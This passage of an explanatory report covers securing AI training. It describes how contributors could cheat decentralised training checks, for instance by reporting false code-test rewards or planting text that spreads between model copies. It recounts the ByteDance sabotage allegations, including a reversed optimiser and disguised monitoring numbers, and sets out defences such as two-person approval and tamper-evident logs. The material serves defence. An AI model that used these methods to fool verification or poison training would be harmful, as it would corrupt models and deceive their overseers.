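| End answers early | Required the maximum length, or an ending to which the model gave a probability above 10% |
| Write answers with a small model and process them with the right one | Looked for too many tokens that the right model considered unlikely |
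| Send a file that crashes the training software | Checked the file's format and the range of its numbers |

Contributors also had to start from the right weights, so each machine compared the checksum of its download with the trainer's. If the checksums differed, the machine waited for the next version instead of downloading the same one again.

The fingerprints come from TOPLOC, a method that needs only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 80 KB for a 10,000-token answer (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, *TOPLOC*, 2025). A checking machine processes the finished answer in one pass, which is up to 100 times as fast as generating it, and allows for small rounding differences. Making the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%. The company checked a random sample of the submissions, usually within a minute, and expelled any machine that sent a bad file.

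One gap was in the scoring of code. The contributors' machines ran the tests on the model's programs and reported the reward. A machine that reported 1 for a failed program would have passed the range check, because 1 is a normal reward.

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) describes another gap: the original TOPLOC could confirm the model's calculations but not that the model had chosen the tokens. A contributor could write any text, run it through the right model and produce a genuine fingerprint. The check for unlikely tokens would catch only some of this text. The risk is serious because planted text can spread. In *Hail to the Thief* (2025), several machines trained their own copies of a model on one another's answers, and a single attacker got planted content into more than 60% of the honest copies' answers within 20 rounds.

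Prime Intellect's second version makes the random choices repeatable, so a checker can confirm them. It also handles models split across several machines. If the final answer fails, the checker goes through the machines in order and withholds the reward from the first one with a wrong result.

Miahi and Belilovsky used a similar check in the PULSE internet test. It needs four bytes per token and is based on the 32 largest of the model's internal values. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, on one central cluster of 512 GPUs, according to inference.sh's *Intellect 3*. When one company controls all the machines, most of these checks are unnecessary, but insiders remain a risk.

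### When an authorised person is the problem

A valid signature shows that somebody with the right key signed those exact files. It doesn't show that the training data was clean, or that the people who wrote the code and approved the release acted honestly. If a company trains on a poisoned dataset and records this accurately, the model will pass every check described above.

The best-known example is from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had dismissed an intern in August for interfering with the training of a model. It called rumours that the case had cost it millions of dollars and involved over 8,000 GPUs "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*. Shine's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* cites an internal memo according to which the intern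 was unhappy with how the company shared out resources and tampered with code in June and July 2024, disrupting one research project. The company sued the intern for 8 million yuan.

ByteDance and the former intern still disagree about what happened. Yang (2026) reports in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* that a court ordered the former intern to pay 500,000 yuan. He admits stopping or freezing another intern's programs about five times over roughly ten days, but denies poisoning a model. ByteDance has appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026, according to ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

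That month, former colleagues published a much more serious account, which Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises. They allege that the sabotage lasted nearly five months and included code that reversed the optimiser, caused rare communication failures and disguised the numbers engineers use to monitor training. He had not publicly answered these specific allegations when the article appeared.

This kind of sabotage would be hard to catch with signatures. A reversed optimiser moves the weights in the direction that increases the error, but the company can still sign the resulting checkpoint. *Training Witnesses* would expose the change if it were missing from the declared code. If someone had added it to the declared code, every replay would reproduce the bad result and pass.

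In 2026, a Beijing court sentenced an engineer to five years and ten months in prison in the city's first criminal case over the sabotage of an AI model, according to Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026). Companies can use three older security practices to make such sabotage harder.

*Two-person approval* means that nobody can make an important change alone. A second engineer has to approve each change to the training code, and the cluster runs only approved versions. This safeguard fails if staff can still edit files directly on the cluster. For releases, the company can require signatures from any two of three key holders. One dishonest employee or one stolen key is then not enough to release a model, and one key holder's absence doesn't block a release.

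*Logged changes* let investigators find out who did what. Each entry should identify the person, the code version and the job, and include a hash of the previous entry. If someone alters entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. The log also has to be on a separate machine with its own clock, because someone who controls the whole log could rewrite every entry. The ByteDance colleagues allege that the scripts used false timestamps to mislead investigators, which would not work against such a log.

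*Separating duties* limits what one person can access. The people who write the training code should not also approve releases, and those who prepare the data should not control the tests. The people who run the log should not be able to start training jobs. According to the colleagues, the first project affected at ByteDance kept some of its prepared training data on a server shared by the whole group. Giving everyone outside the project read-only access would have made that data harder to tamper with.

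These practices don't stop two people who collude, or a reviewer who approves changes without reading them. They also slow down urgent repairs, for example when a fault appears at night and only one engineer is on duty. A company can prepare for this by having two people approve a fallback version in advance and letting one person switch to it.
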